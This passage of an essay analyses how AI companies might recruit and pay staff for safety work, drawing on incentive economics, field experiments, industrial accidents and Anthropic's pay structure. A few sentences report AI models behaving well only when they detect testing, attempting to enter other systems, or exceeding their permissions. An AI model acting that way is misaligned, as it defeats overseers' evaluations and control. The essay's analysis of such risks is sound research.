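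The model understates the case for selection because its employer can always see whether the project succeeded. An AI company may never learn that the four runs needed an explanation. If it cannot see success, it cannot pay a bonus for it, and the worker's effort is θ. The engineer who does not care does not open the log, while the one with θ = 0.4 still has a 40% chance of finding the cause.

The most important assumption is that worker and employer share the mission. In the model, success means the same thing to both, even if they value it differently. If the company counts an early release as success and the engineer counts a safe one, her care for safety doesn't make her work harder on what the company wants, and the company has no financial reason to look for people like her. By contrast, an engineer passionate about building powerful AI would have a high θ and work hard for a small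 bonus, but might have little interest in the odd runs.

The worker and employer may also disagree in smaller ways, such as over how to pursue the mission. Suppose this disagreement lowers θ from 0.4 to 0.1. The best bonus is then 0.35, and effort is 0.45. The employer could make the worker care more by compromising on the mission, but only if it can commit to the compromise. If it chooses the mission after hiring, it will choose the one it prefers, and workers who expect this may not join. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees may help protect the mission from such drift.

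Shared aims also make an organisation harder to change. Suppose a new plan would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.8 to 0.9 but reduce θ from 0.4 to 0.2 because the staff dislike it. The employer's expected gain would fall from 0.36 to about 0.30, so the employer would do better to drop the plan. This is good for safety if the plan is to sell the model before anyone has tested it properly. But staff who consider themselves careful might be just as discouraged by an order to let outsiders check their work, and that could be a mistake.

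Besley and Ghatak apply the model to Britain under Margaret Thatcher. They argue that her efforts to change the mission of public bureaucracies reduced motivation, but that this had little effect on pay schemes because unemployment was high. When jobs became plentiful and private pay rose in the 1990s, public employers began to consider incentives like those in private firms. This interpretation fits the model, but they do not test it against other explanations.

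### Baum's argument about AI developers

Seth Baum was early to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In a 2016 working paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published in a journal a year later, he argued that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" as rules and financial incentives, which had received most of researchers' attention.

He gives two examples of how people react to rules. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn flags in protest against the ban. Similarly, a safety rule for AI might work with little enforcement if developers thought it sensible, or provoke them to look for loopholes if they thought it insulting.

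In his summary of the paper, Baum also suggests influencing developers' motives directly by encouraging social norms that favor beneficial AI, choosing messengers whom developers respect, framing the message attractively and stigmatizing harmful designs. If leading researchers treated skipping a test as shameful, for instance, an ambitious engineer might run the test to protect her reputation, and perhaps later because she had come to think it mattered.

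Since there was little research on how to promote beneficial AI, Baum relied on examples from other fields. Those examples show that attitudes can determine whether a rule works, but they can't establish that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones. His argument also isn't mainly about hiring. If norms and respected colleagues can make an indifferent engineer care, a company has less need to hire people who already do.

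### Missionaries and mercenaries

AI companies have used similar arguments when competing for staff. In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" team. Sam Altman claimed that it had offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta disputed the figure internally (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*). At least five prominent OpenAI researchers joined Meta, including Trapit Bansal, who helped create OpenAI's o-series models.

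Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* reports that Altman responded in a message to staff, later seen by Wired, that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." In the same message, he announced a review of pay for the entire research organisation. According to Nolan, Altman also told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's, a financial argument that seems at odds with his appeal to mission.

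Gizmodo took OpenAI's pay review as an admission that the mission might no longer be enough. That is probably right, but the researchers may still have cared about the mission. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer with a generous rival has to pay more even to workers who share its aims. Those workers still cost less to keep than people who don't care, but a large enough offer can lure them away.

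Meta reportedly offered several Anthropic employees packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that he would not match them, because special offers for a few people would be unfair to everyone else and would damage the company's culture, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's*. Altman had also promised to treat researchers fairly and not only reward those Meta had approached, but he was prepared to raise pay more widely.

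Many Anthropic employees reportedly stayed despite the offers, which is some evidence that the company had hired people who cared about more than immediate pay. But Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, so staying could also have been a sensible financial decision. Eastern Eye adds that by 2026 Amodei was reportedly worried that some new recruits were coming for the money.

A researcher who is truly committed to the mission may still not be the person a safety team needs. Altman told his staff that OpenAI cared about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in a good way". One researcher may be devoted to building AGI, and another to making sure it is built in a good way. Both might turn down Meta's money, but on the afternoon before the release they could disagree about whether to spend two days on the four runs.

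### When people who care are biased

People who care enough to do extra work often care more about one kind of mistake than another. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Canice Prendergast (2007) argues that this bias can help or harm an employer, depending on the job. He concludes that the best official often does not share the employer's preferences, which challenges Mansbridge as well as Besley and Ghatak.

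Prendergast considers officials who must decide how to treat a client. Finding the right answer takes tedious work that the employer can't observe, so officials will do more of it if they care about the result. A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if he needs it, so a sympathetic doctor has good reason to examine him carefully. A tax cheat, however, doesn't want his accounts examined, and an inspector who sympathises with him has a reason to do the job badly. The tax office is therefore better off with inspectors who are somewhat hostile to taxpayers.

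Complaints can strengthen this effect. An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random mistakes with change. Customers who get too little can complain, but those who get too much have no reason to, so customers gain on average from the assistant's carelessness. Similarly, an official who favors clients has less reason to be accurate when clients point out only the mistakes that hurt them.

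An evaluator is in a similar position when her client is the team that built the model. That team usually wants the model to pass whether or not it is safe. If she wrongly fails it, the team will protest and someone will probably repeat the test, but the team has no reason to complain if she wrongly passes it. Prendergast's reasoning therefore favors an evaluator who distrusts the team and would be pleased to find a fault. She might open the log on the four runs sooner than an evaluator who simply wished the company well.

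One reply to the objection that motivated workers are biased is that an employer can match the kind of motive to the task. Sympathy suits a researcher who designs how a model responds to people in distress, because those people want their needs understood accurately. Suspicion suits a security officer, since a thief benefits when the officer is careless. An executive who decides on releases has to weigh the mistakes that either motive can cause, so a strong bias in either direction could be dangerous.

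The reply works only if someone can correct the mistakes the bias causes. A suspicious evaluator may fail a safe model because she did not look hard enough for a harmless explanation. If the product team can ask for another test, her suspicion does little harm. If her decision is final, the company may abandon a good model or learn to ignore her. If the appeal goes to an executive who badly wants the release, he may overturn her correct decisions along with her mistakes.

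Matching also requires the employer to know what applicants care about. Otherwise it must hope that the right people apply, and Prendergast shows that this may not happen. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* finds that when potential applicants differ enough in their preferences, those with moderate views stay away, and the jobs go to the people the employer most wants and those it least wants. Stronger financial incentives can make recruitment worse by attracting people motivated by money, although economists who recruited health workers in Zambia have since tested whether ambitious applicants serve the public less well.

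A job testing AI models could attract people who fear the technology as well as people who love it and hope to move on to building it. Prendergast's argument favors the first group for this work, but applicants from either group could truthfully tell an interviewer that they care deeply about AI.

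## Experiments that separate selection from incentives

A new pay scheme usually changes who does the work as well as how hard they try. Suppose an AI company starts paying its ten evaluators a bonus for each serious fault they find. Before the change, each found 20 a year. A year later, the average is 30. The six who stayed find 24 each, while four newcomers find 39 each.

If the newcomers had only matched the six, the average would be 24. The bonus therefore seems to have raised the average by 4 faults through effort and by 6 through a change of people. But nobody has seen the newcomers work without a bonus. They may be better evaluators, or they may respond more strongly to money, in which case they would do no better than anyone else on a fixed salary.

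The distinction affects what a company should do next. If the bonus works by making people try harder, the company can expect an immediate gain from its current team, but may lose it when the payments stop. If the bonus works by attracting better people, the gain will come slowly as staff leave and are replaced, and a different job advertisement might achieve much of the same effect for less money.

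### Advertising one contract and paying another

Researchers can separate the two effects by varying the terms that applicants see independently of the terms they later work under. In the full version of this design, researchers randomly choose which places advertise a bonus and which advertise a fixed wage. After hiring, they randomly choose which workers get the bonus.

Some people who applied for a fixed wage then work for a bonus, alongside others who applied for the bonus. Both groups now face the same incentives, so any average difference in their work comes from who answered each advertisement. To measure the effect of the incentive, researchers compare people who answered the same advertisement but received different contracts.

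The design works only if applicants don't see both advertisements, so researchers usually vary them by region. People may also resent getting a contract they did not apply for, which could make the new contract look worse than it is.

### Windscreen fitters at Safelite

Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* is the best-known attempt to separate the effects of selection and incentives, though it did not use random draws. Lazear studied Safelite, a large American company that replaces car windscreens. Between 1994 and 1995, Safelite switched from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay workers for each unit they complete.

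The company's records covered individual fitters for up to about a year and a half, so Lazear could compare the same person's output before and after the switch to piece rates. This isolates the effect of the incentive. He could then compare that gain with the gain for the whole workforce, and the difference between the two gains reflects who joined and who left. Fast fitters earn more than slow ones under piece rates, so the switch gave fast fitters a reason to join and stay.

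In the version of Lazear's study published in 2000, output per worker rose by 44%. Half of that increase came from selection and half from incentives, according to Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*. An earlier draft put the increase between about 20% and 36%, depending on what Lazear held constant, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Workers received about half of the gain in their own productivity as higher wages, and the measured quality of their work changed little.

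Safelite was a single company and it chose when to make the change, so other things may have improved in the same months. Fitters also get faster with practice, so a comparison of the same person over time has to allow for that. Selection at Safelite meant attracting people who were good at fitting windscreens, and Lazear's figures do not measure whether they cared more about the drivers.

### Health workers in Zambia

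In 2010 the Zambian government created the civil service job of community health assistant and set out to recruit two assistants for each of 167 rural communities. They would visit households, give health advice and refer people to clinics. The job was a first step towards better-paid posts such as nurse. Officials hoped this would attract able applicants but feared it would put off people who wanted to help their neighbours.

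Ashraf and colleagues tested this by varying only the recruitment message. They randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group used the phrase "gain skills and boost your career" and listed the higher posts a recruit might reach. Posters in the other used the question "Want to serve your community?" and described the benefits to family and neighbours. The entry requirements were the same, and neither poster gave the wage.

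The recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion. To check that their expectations had converged, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards describing the benefits of the job. On arrival, people recruited with the career posters put 16% of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12%. Almost two years later, the figures were 16% and 15%. Since both groups now had the same pay and prospects, any lasting difference in their work should come from which people each poster had attracted.

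Among the 307 health workers who took up their posts, those recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits over 18 months, an average of 94 more than the other group's 319. About two-thirds of the extra visits were repeat visits to the same households. The career-poster group also organised nearly twice as many community meetings, although both groups reported working similar hours.

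The researchers counted visits from text messages that the workers sent themselves, so an ambitious worker could have exaggerated. But the messages agreed fairly well with government records and with what households said in a survey. Clinics also became busier in the districts with career posters, where the number of women giving birth at health centres rose by an amount equal to 30% of the earlier level in the other districts.

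In the survey, the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower in the districts with career posters than in the other districts, where it was 21%. That estimate is less certain than the estimated increase in visits, partly because it comes from fewer than 600 children.

### Why the career posters did not bring in less caring staff

Officials' fears were partly justified. The career posters attracted people with better exam results and more ambition, but their average score for prosocial motivation was 2.34, compared with 2.51 for people who answered the community posters. That gap could easily have arisen by chance. Among the people the government hired, however, the average was 2.55 in both groups.

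The explanation in Ashraf and colleagues' model is that able people can earn more in private work than in the health job, so those who apply for the health job must have another reason to want it.

Suppose the job's pay and prospects are worth 5 to everyone, and the satisfaction of helping is worth between 0 and 5, depending on the person. People apply if the total exceeds the value of their best alternative.

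- Someone with an alternative worth 6 applies only if helping is worth more than 1 to her.
- An abler person with an alternative worth 9 applies only if helping is worth more than 4 to her.

Now suppose better career prospects raise the value of the job from 5 to 7, not counting the satisfaction of helping. The person with an alternative worth 6 will apply even if she does not care about helping, so the average applicant may care less. But the job can now attract someone with an alternative worth 11, if she values helping at more than 4. She is more able than anyone who would have applied before, and she cares as much as the most able of them.

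The result therefore depended on whom the selection panels chose. Each panel had five members, including health officials and local residents, and gave most weight to ability. An applicant with one of the three best exam results in her community was 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to win a place. Being among the three most prosocial applicants added only 3 to 7 points. By choosing the most able people, the panels mostly avoided applicants who had applied for the career and cared little about the community.

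If the panels had chosen applicants at random, the typical prosocial score would have been about 2.46 with the career posters and 2.54 with the community posters. Prendergast's warning that stronger rewards can attract people motivated by money may therefore have held for some applicants, but not for those who were hired.

However, half of the measure of prosocial motivation came from asking applicants whether they expected to be in the community in five to ten years. Someone who hoped to leave and train as a nurse might answer no and still care a great deal about her patients, so the score may exaggerate the difference between the two pools. The evidence is better for the people hired. *Do-gooders and go-getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found that both groups of hires also gave away similar amounts in a game with real money.

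The employer could not easily have achieved the same result by raising its entry requirements. Exam scores and other measured traits explained 44% of the difference in visits, and unmeasured traits explained the rest. Ambitious recruits did not abandon the job, either. Retention was the same in both groups after 18 months, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training.

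### Teachers in Rwanda

The Zambian experiment varied only who applied. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) varied both the advertisement and the contract for primary school teachers in Rwanda.

An experiment in Rwanda compared two teacher contracts that cost the same. One gave 100,000 Rwandan francs, about $136 or 15% of a year's salary, to the best fifth of teachers in each district. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' test results and half from the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and an observed lesson. The other contract gave every teacher 20,000 francs. A teacher with an average chance of winning could expect the same amount from either contract, but one who expected to finish in the top fifth had a reason to prefer the first.

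The researchers divided six districts into 18 labour markets by subject. Jobs were advertised with the bonus in seven markets, with the fixed payment in seven, and with a mixture in four. Once the new teachers had their posts, the researchers randomized again, assigning 85 schools to the bonus and 79 to the fixed payment regardless of what had been advertised.

To prevent resentment, every new teacher who stayed to the end of the year also received 80,000 francs. A teacher who had applied for the bonus and lost the chance to earn it could therefore still collect 100,000 francs, the same amount as the bonus. Nobody refused the new contract, and the researchers found no sign that disappointment affected teachers' work.

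The two advertisements attracted applicants with almost identical exam results, but the people who got the jobs differed in generosity. Soon after the teachers started work, the researchers gave each of them 2,000 francs to keep or to spend on notebooks and pens for pupils. Those recruited with the bonus gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller than the others did. Critics of performance pay expect this kind of result.

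Yet in the second year, pupils of teachers recruited with the bonus gained 0.04 standard deviations more than pupils of the other recruits, whichever contract the teachers actually worked under. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.16, so the true effect of selection may be zero.

Working under the bonus contract had a clearer effect, raising learning by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year, almost the same as the gain from the cameras in Rajasthan. Teacher attendance was also 8 percentage points higher, on a base of nearly 90%. The total gain from advertising the bonus and then paying it was 0.20 standard deviations, of which four-fifths came from the incentive.

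The smaller share could still matter, because measured differences between the new teachers were small. An improvement of 0.04, if real, would lift an average recruit above about 73% of those who had applied for the fixed payment. The experiment covered only 18 labour markets, too few to establish whether the improvement was real.

Less generous recruits did no worse even in schools that paid everyone the same, which suggests that the bonus wasn't making up for their lack of generosity. Perhaps willingness to buy notebooks is a poor guide to how well someone teaches, or perhaps the bonus attracted people who were rightly confident in their teaching. Either way, people who seem less generous on a test are not necessarily worse workers.

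The experiment lasted two years and included about 240 new teachers. They were all already qualified, so it could not measure whether a permanent bonus would also change who trains to be a teacher. About 80% of recruits stayed into the second year under either contract, so the bonus did not drive out many people. The experiment offers only weak evidence on crowding out, meaning whether the bonus weakened the motives of those who stayed.

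### Surgeons in Pennsylvania

An employer can know how much selection matters without knowing why particular people work well. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, compared two reasons among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania after report cards on the quality of their operations were introduced.

A bad report could lead a surgeon to improve because she was losing patients, and therefore money, or because she learned that she was doing worse than she had believed. Kolstad separated the two motives by looking at information that was new to surgeons but did not affect patient demand, so surgeons who improved in response to it could not have been doing so for money. He found that this intrinsic response was four times as large as the response to profit.

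This is impressive evidence that professionals may improve without extra pay, but it doesn't show that pay would be ineffective. Knowledge at Wharton's account of the research suggests that few patients look up quality reports when they choose a doctor, and that technical language puts many of them off. The reports may therefore have put little of the surgeons' income at risk, and a large bonus for good results might have had more effect.

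The intrinsic response was not necessarily prosocial, since a surgeon may hate to rank below a colleague. The motive makes little difference to the patient as long as the report measures what matters.

Kolstad's result also complicates the choice between hiring well and monitoring. The surgeons needed the report cards to discover that they could do better, so even people with good motives may benefit from having their work measured. Surgeons who cared only about money would have improved much less in response to the report cards.

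Khan's experiment in Pakistan also studied motivation, comparing an emphasis on mission with performance pay. Such comparisons help an employer with an existing team, but they don't show who would have applied if the employer had advertised the mission or the pay.

### How much came from selection

| Study | What changed | Main result | Due to who did the work | Due to incentives on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
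| Lazear | Hourly wages gave way to piece rates | 44% more output per worker | 22 percentage points | 22 percentage points |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Only the recruitment posters differed | 29% more household visits | All of it | None, since pay and prospects were the same |
| Leaver and colleagues | Advertised and actual contracts varied separately | 0.20 standard deviations more learning in the second year | 0.04, which may be zero | 0.16 |
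| Kolstad | Surgeons received new information about their results | Intrinsic response four times the response to profit | Not measured | Smaller than the intrinsic response |

The share of the effect that comes from selection varies widely, plausibly because the experiments differed in two ways. The Zambian posters described the same job in two quite different ways, and anyone with the right school certificate could apply. In Rwanda, all qualified applicants had already chosen to train as teachers, and the two contracts were worth the same on average. Selection can have a large effect only if a new offer attracts different people and those people would do the job differently.

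The table also groups together workers who were better in different ways. The fitters were faster, and the Zambian health workers were more able and more ambitious. Neither gain came from hiring people who cared more. The evidence that selection matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting for good motives matters.

### What carries over to AI companies

These studies show that the wording of a job advertisement may affect performance as much as a bonus does. To gather its own evidence, an AI company could send different recruitment messages to two randomly chosen groups of researchers, hire from both and give everyone the same contract.

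The company would struggle to learn much from the results, however. With about 240 new teachers, Leaver and colleagues could not distinguish a small effect of selection from none. A company that hires 30 evaluators a year would need eight years to hire that many. Its applicants also talk to one another and read the same websites, whereas the two Zambian posters hung in districts far enough apart that few people would have seen both.

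The reassuring result about ambition is harder to apply to AI companies. Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results only where everyone knows the job benefits society, selectors can recognise ability, and able people earn less in the job than they would elsewhere. AI companies probably meet the first two conditions for much of their safety work, but they often fail the third because they pay able people extremely well. The most able applicant may have no better offer to give up, so her application is weak evidence that she cares about benefiting society.

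In the earlier example, this would be like raising the job's value to 12 for the person whose alternative is worth 11. She would apply even if helping were worth nothing to her, so a panel that chose the most able people would no longer also get caring ones. An outside evaluator that pays much less than the AI companies is closer to the Zambian case. When a brilliant engineer takes a large pay cut to work there, the employer has some reason to think she wants to do the work.

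AI companies also compete for the same people, whereas each Zambian community recruited from its own residents. If an AI company hires a careful evaluator away from a rival, its own tests may improve while the rival's get worse. The field gains only if the evaluator does more useful work in her new job than she would have done elsewhere.

The most serious difference is that the researchers studied jobs that leave frequent, countable evidence of whether someone is doing them well. A fitter installs windscreens every week, a teacher's pupils can take a test every year, and a health worker makes hundreds of visits. The engineer who ignores four odd test runs may leave no evidence, and her decision may make no difference for years.

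The less generous Rwandan teachers also knew that someone would test their pupils and visit their classrooms, so their good results are weak evidence of how people behave when they don't expect to be checked. None of the studies put staff in the position of the engineer, who could lose $2 million in share value by reporting bad news. We can learn little about that situation from how people respond to a $136 bonus.

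Disasters are so rare that it is almost impossible to measure directly whether careful hiring prevents them. Suppose it halved an AI company's yearly chance of a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data from companies that hired carefully, and as many from companies that did not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. They would have to count something more frequent instead, such as the odd test runs that staff investigate. But staff who knew this would have a reason to investigate more runs, whether or not those runs mattered.

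## Whether safe work can be measured well enough to reward

An employer can reward safe work only if it can tell safe work from unsafe work. An AI company can do this for some of its testing. If an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous advice in 3% of 1,000 conversations, a second evaluator can check the figure by running the conversations again, much as a second team repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

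Other safety work produces little that anyone can check. If the four odd runs turn out to be harmless, the engineer who spent two days on them has no result to show, but everyone knows whether the model was released on time.

### A bonus for speed

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job includes several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

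A small version of their model has an engineer who divides her effort between speed, *a*, and safety, *s*. The company pays a bonus *b* for each unit of speed. It cannot measure safety, so it pays nothing for it, but she values each unit of safety at *m* because she cares about the result. Her effort costs her

*a*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *as*/2.

The first two terms mean that each task becomes more tiring the more of it she does. The third means that work on one task makes the other harder, as happens when both compete for the same hours. She therefore chooses *a* and *s* to maximise

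*ba* + *ms* − (*a*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *as*/2).

At her best choice, a little more of either task costs her exactly as much as it brings her. That gives *b* = *a* + *s*/2 for speed and *m* = *s* + *a*/2 for safety. Solving the two equations together gives

*s* = (*m* − *b*/2)/0.75 and *a* = (*b* − *m*/2)/0.75.

| | Speed bonus (*b*) | Concern for safety (*m*) | Speed effort (*a*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
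|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Large bonus | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Large bonus, engineer who cares more | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Safety work only, no speed bonus | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

Raising the bonus from 0.4 to 1.0 cuts the engineer's safety effort by three-quarters, although she cares about safety as much as before. At a bonus of 1.2 she stops working on safety. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a larger bonus can only increase effort, because the worker has a single task.

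The company can restore the original safety effort by hiring someone with *m* = 0.9. This is a good argument for careful hiring, but a larger speed bonus can quickly cancel the benefit. Each time the bonus rises by 1, the company needs recruits whose concern for safety is 0.5 higher. A bonus of 2 would require *m* = 1.4, and there may not be many such people.

Changing the job may work better than changing who does it. Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting easily measured tasks in some jobs and hard-to-measure tasks in others, with weaker incentives for the second group. In the last row of the table, the original engineer works only on safety, for a fixed wage, and does more safety work than the engineer who cares more but has a speed bonus. However, the company now needs someone else to do the fast work. Separating the two jobs may also lose useful knowledge, since the person who built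 a model often best understands its odd behavior.

The result depends on the two tasks competing. If the third cost term were negative, so that each task made the other easier, a speed bonus would increase safety effort. Better testing software might have this effect because it finds faults sooner and saves time later, but spending two days reading logs just before a release would not.

The speed bonus can also be promotion or praise from colleagues, so a company with no formal bonuses may still have a high *b*.

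### Penalties for rare disasters

A company that cannot measure safety effort could instead punish whoever was responsible after something goes wrong, but this fails for large harms. Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is judgment-proof if she cannot pay for all the harm she might cause. She can't lose more than she has, so she has no more financial reason to prevent an enormous loss than to prevent one that would only just bankrupt her.

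Suppose skipping a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so removing the risk is worth almost that much. But an engineer who can lose at most $5 million faces an expected penalty of only $500. At OpenAI, where stock-based pay averages $1.5 million a year, two days of an employee's time cost about $12,000, not counting salary, so a selfish engineer would not give up even an hour's pay to avoid this penalty.

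The founders of an AI company have far more to lose. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) estimated that each co-founder's stake would be worth between $21 billion and $30 billion. If the same 1 in 10,000 disaster would destroy the company, a founder with a $21 billion stake faces an expected loss of $2.1 million, more than the expected harm to everyone else.

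But the same shares also reward taking the risk. If releasing the model without the test raises the share price by 0.1%, the founder gains $21 million. For someone whose wealth is all in shares, taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything is profitable on average if the gain is more than about 0.01%. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. The pledges might weaken both the motive to take the risk and the motive to avoid it, or they might weaken neither, since a founder may care a great deal about what the donated money achieves.

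A company worth more than $1 trillion could pay for $10 billion of harm, so liability can give it a stronger reason to be careful than any penalty on its staff. The company would then have to give the people who run the tests a reason to be careful too. But some possible harms are more than any company could pay for. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic has warned that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people, and no court could collect damages for that.

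### Paying for precautions

One reply is to reward precautions instead of outcomes. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take proper care. Someone with limited wealth may then prefer to take proper care and owe nothing.

An employer can also check precautions before any harm occurs. Suppose the company inspects one in ten safety reviews, and an engineer who skipped a required test loses the same $5 million. Her expected penalty rises from $500 to $500,000, because the punishment no longer depends on a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The company could therefore use a much smaller penalty and still deter her.

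This addresses Shavell's problem well when the company knows which precautions matter. It wouldn't have helped with the four odd runs, because they weren't on the checklist. The company could cover such cases by paying staff $1,000 for every anomaly they investigate, but this would recreate the multitask problem within safety work, because an engineer could earn $20,000 by investigating twenty easy anomalies in the time it takes to investigate a single difficult one.

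Test results can also be hard to interpret even when staff run the test properly, because the model may know it is being tested. Anthropic described this as a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety in a draft of its prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also warned that unexpected abilities may emerge in training and become apparent only after release. If a company rewards a team for good test results, the team could earn its bonus without cheating, even if its model behaves well only during tests.

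### Bonuses for low injury rates

Factories have a longer record of paying for safety. Some reward workers for specific behavior, such as wearing protective equipment. Others use rate-based schemes, which reward low numbers of reported injuries.

Imagine that a factory promises each member of a ten-person crew $500 if nobody reports an injury that month. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs her nine colleagues $500 each, so she may well not report it. The scheme mainly suppresses reports of small injuries, since nobody could hide a death, and those reports might have warned the factory about a larger danger.

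The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed workplace safety incentives in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). It estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries and 14% rewarded safe behavior. Experts and industry officials suggested that rewarding low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. The office found little research on the question, however, so its review makes under-reporting plausible but doesn't establish how common it is.

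The experts' concern about rate-based schemes gives some support to paying for precautions. It also suggests that AI companies should avoid paying the people who report incidents more when there are fewer of them. A security team that gets a bonus for a year with few incidents has a reason to classify a model's attempt to enter another system as a software error.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of the victims were contractors in temporary offices nearby. Some had just returned from a lunch celebrating a month without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

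In its 2007 final report on the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had not given a true picture of its safety. Most personal injuries are falls and cuts, and a refinery can prevent them while the alarms and valves that contain dangerous chemicals fall into disrepair. The refinery's bonuses rewarded low costs and few personal injuries but neglected process safety, the engineers' term for preventing fires, explosions and leaks.

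The board also blamed cost-cutting, pressure to produce and poor maintenance, and its investigation could not separate their effects from the effect of pay, so it did not show that the bonuses caused the explosion. But the bonuses gave managers no reason to correct the other failures, and the good injury figures made those failures easier to overlook.

The board's account also weakens the case for paying for precautions. The board found that staff often ticked off safety requirements on paperwork without meeting them. A company that paid for completed checklists would have paid them in full. To catch this, inspectors would have had to examine the equipment as well as the forms, which is more expensive and requires people who know what to look for.

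A separate panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety across its American refineries. The panel still wanted managers' pay to depend on safety, including process safety, and it wanted BP to develop better measures of process safety. A refinery can, for instance, count small leaks and overdue inspections long before any explosion. An AI company could similarly count known faults remaining at release, or times when a model exceeded its permissions. These measures would be useful, but somebody would still have to notice and report each fault.

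A safety bonus based on a formula that averages many small incidents can pay out even in a year with a disastrous accident. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. It was the worst accident in the company's history. Transocean still judged 2010 to be its best year for safety, because its formula combined the rate of incidents with their potential severity and the totals were good. Executives received part of their safety bonuses and, after public criticism, gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

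### How Anthropic pays its leaders

Anthropic's prospectus gives unusual detail about what an AI company rewards its executives for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of their target pay is equity that vests over time. The company says it aims to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The 2026 awards also have a performance condition, which concerns the stock market listing. NDTV Profit mentions no safety target in the awards, though Anthropic may still consider safety when it sets salaries or promotes people.

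Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that if nobody can measure safety well, a poor safety target might do more harm than having none, as long as the company also avoids strong rewards for speed. Anthropic pays its seven co-founders equally, so one who argues for delaying a release earns no less than one who argues for going ahead. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant quoted by Gerut, calls this unusual and says that companies generally move towards linking founders' pay to their positions.

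Even with equal pay, the founders all benefit from a high share price. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units each, then another 537,000 units each in July. Gerut values these grants at about $505 million per person if the company is worth $2 trillion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive, because releases drive revenue. Its leaders therefore have a financial reason to care about speed, even without a bonus for it.

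SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, both tied to the company's market value. One also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centers in space. Gerut mentions no safety condition in either award. The awards show that a board can tie pay to an unusual goal besides profit, but it is much easier to verify that people live on Mars than that a model is safe.

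Anthropic has done more to limit the financial interests of the people who oversee its executives. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and its special shares carry no right to profits. Its chair, Neil Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express. A fixed fee is close to the best form of pay in Holmström and Milgrom's model when work is hard to measure.

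The directors the trust elects have a larger stake. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, directors from outside the company receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, shares worth $325,000, so about three-quarters of their basic pay is stock. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. KSL reports that he is also one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee. He would be well placed to propose linking executive pay to safety if Anthropic wanted to do so.

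As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty allows directors to give up some profit for safety, but it provides no financial reward to anyone for doing so.

### Microsoft's bonus for security

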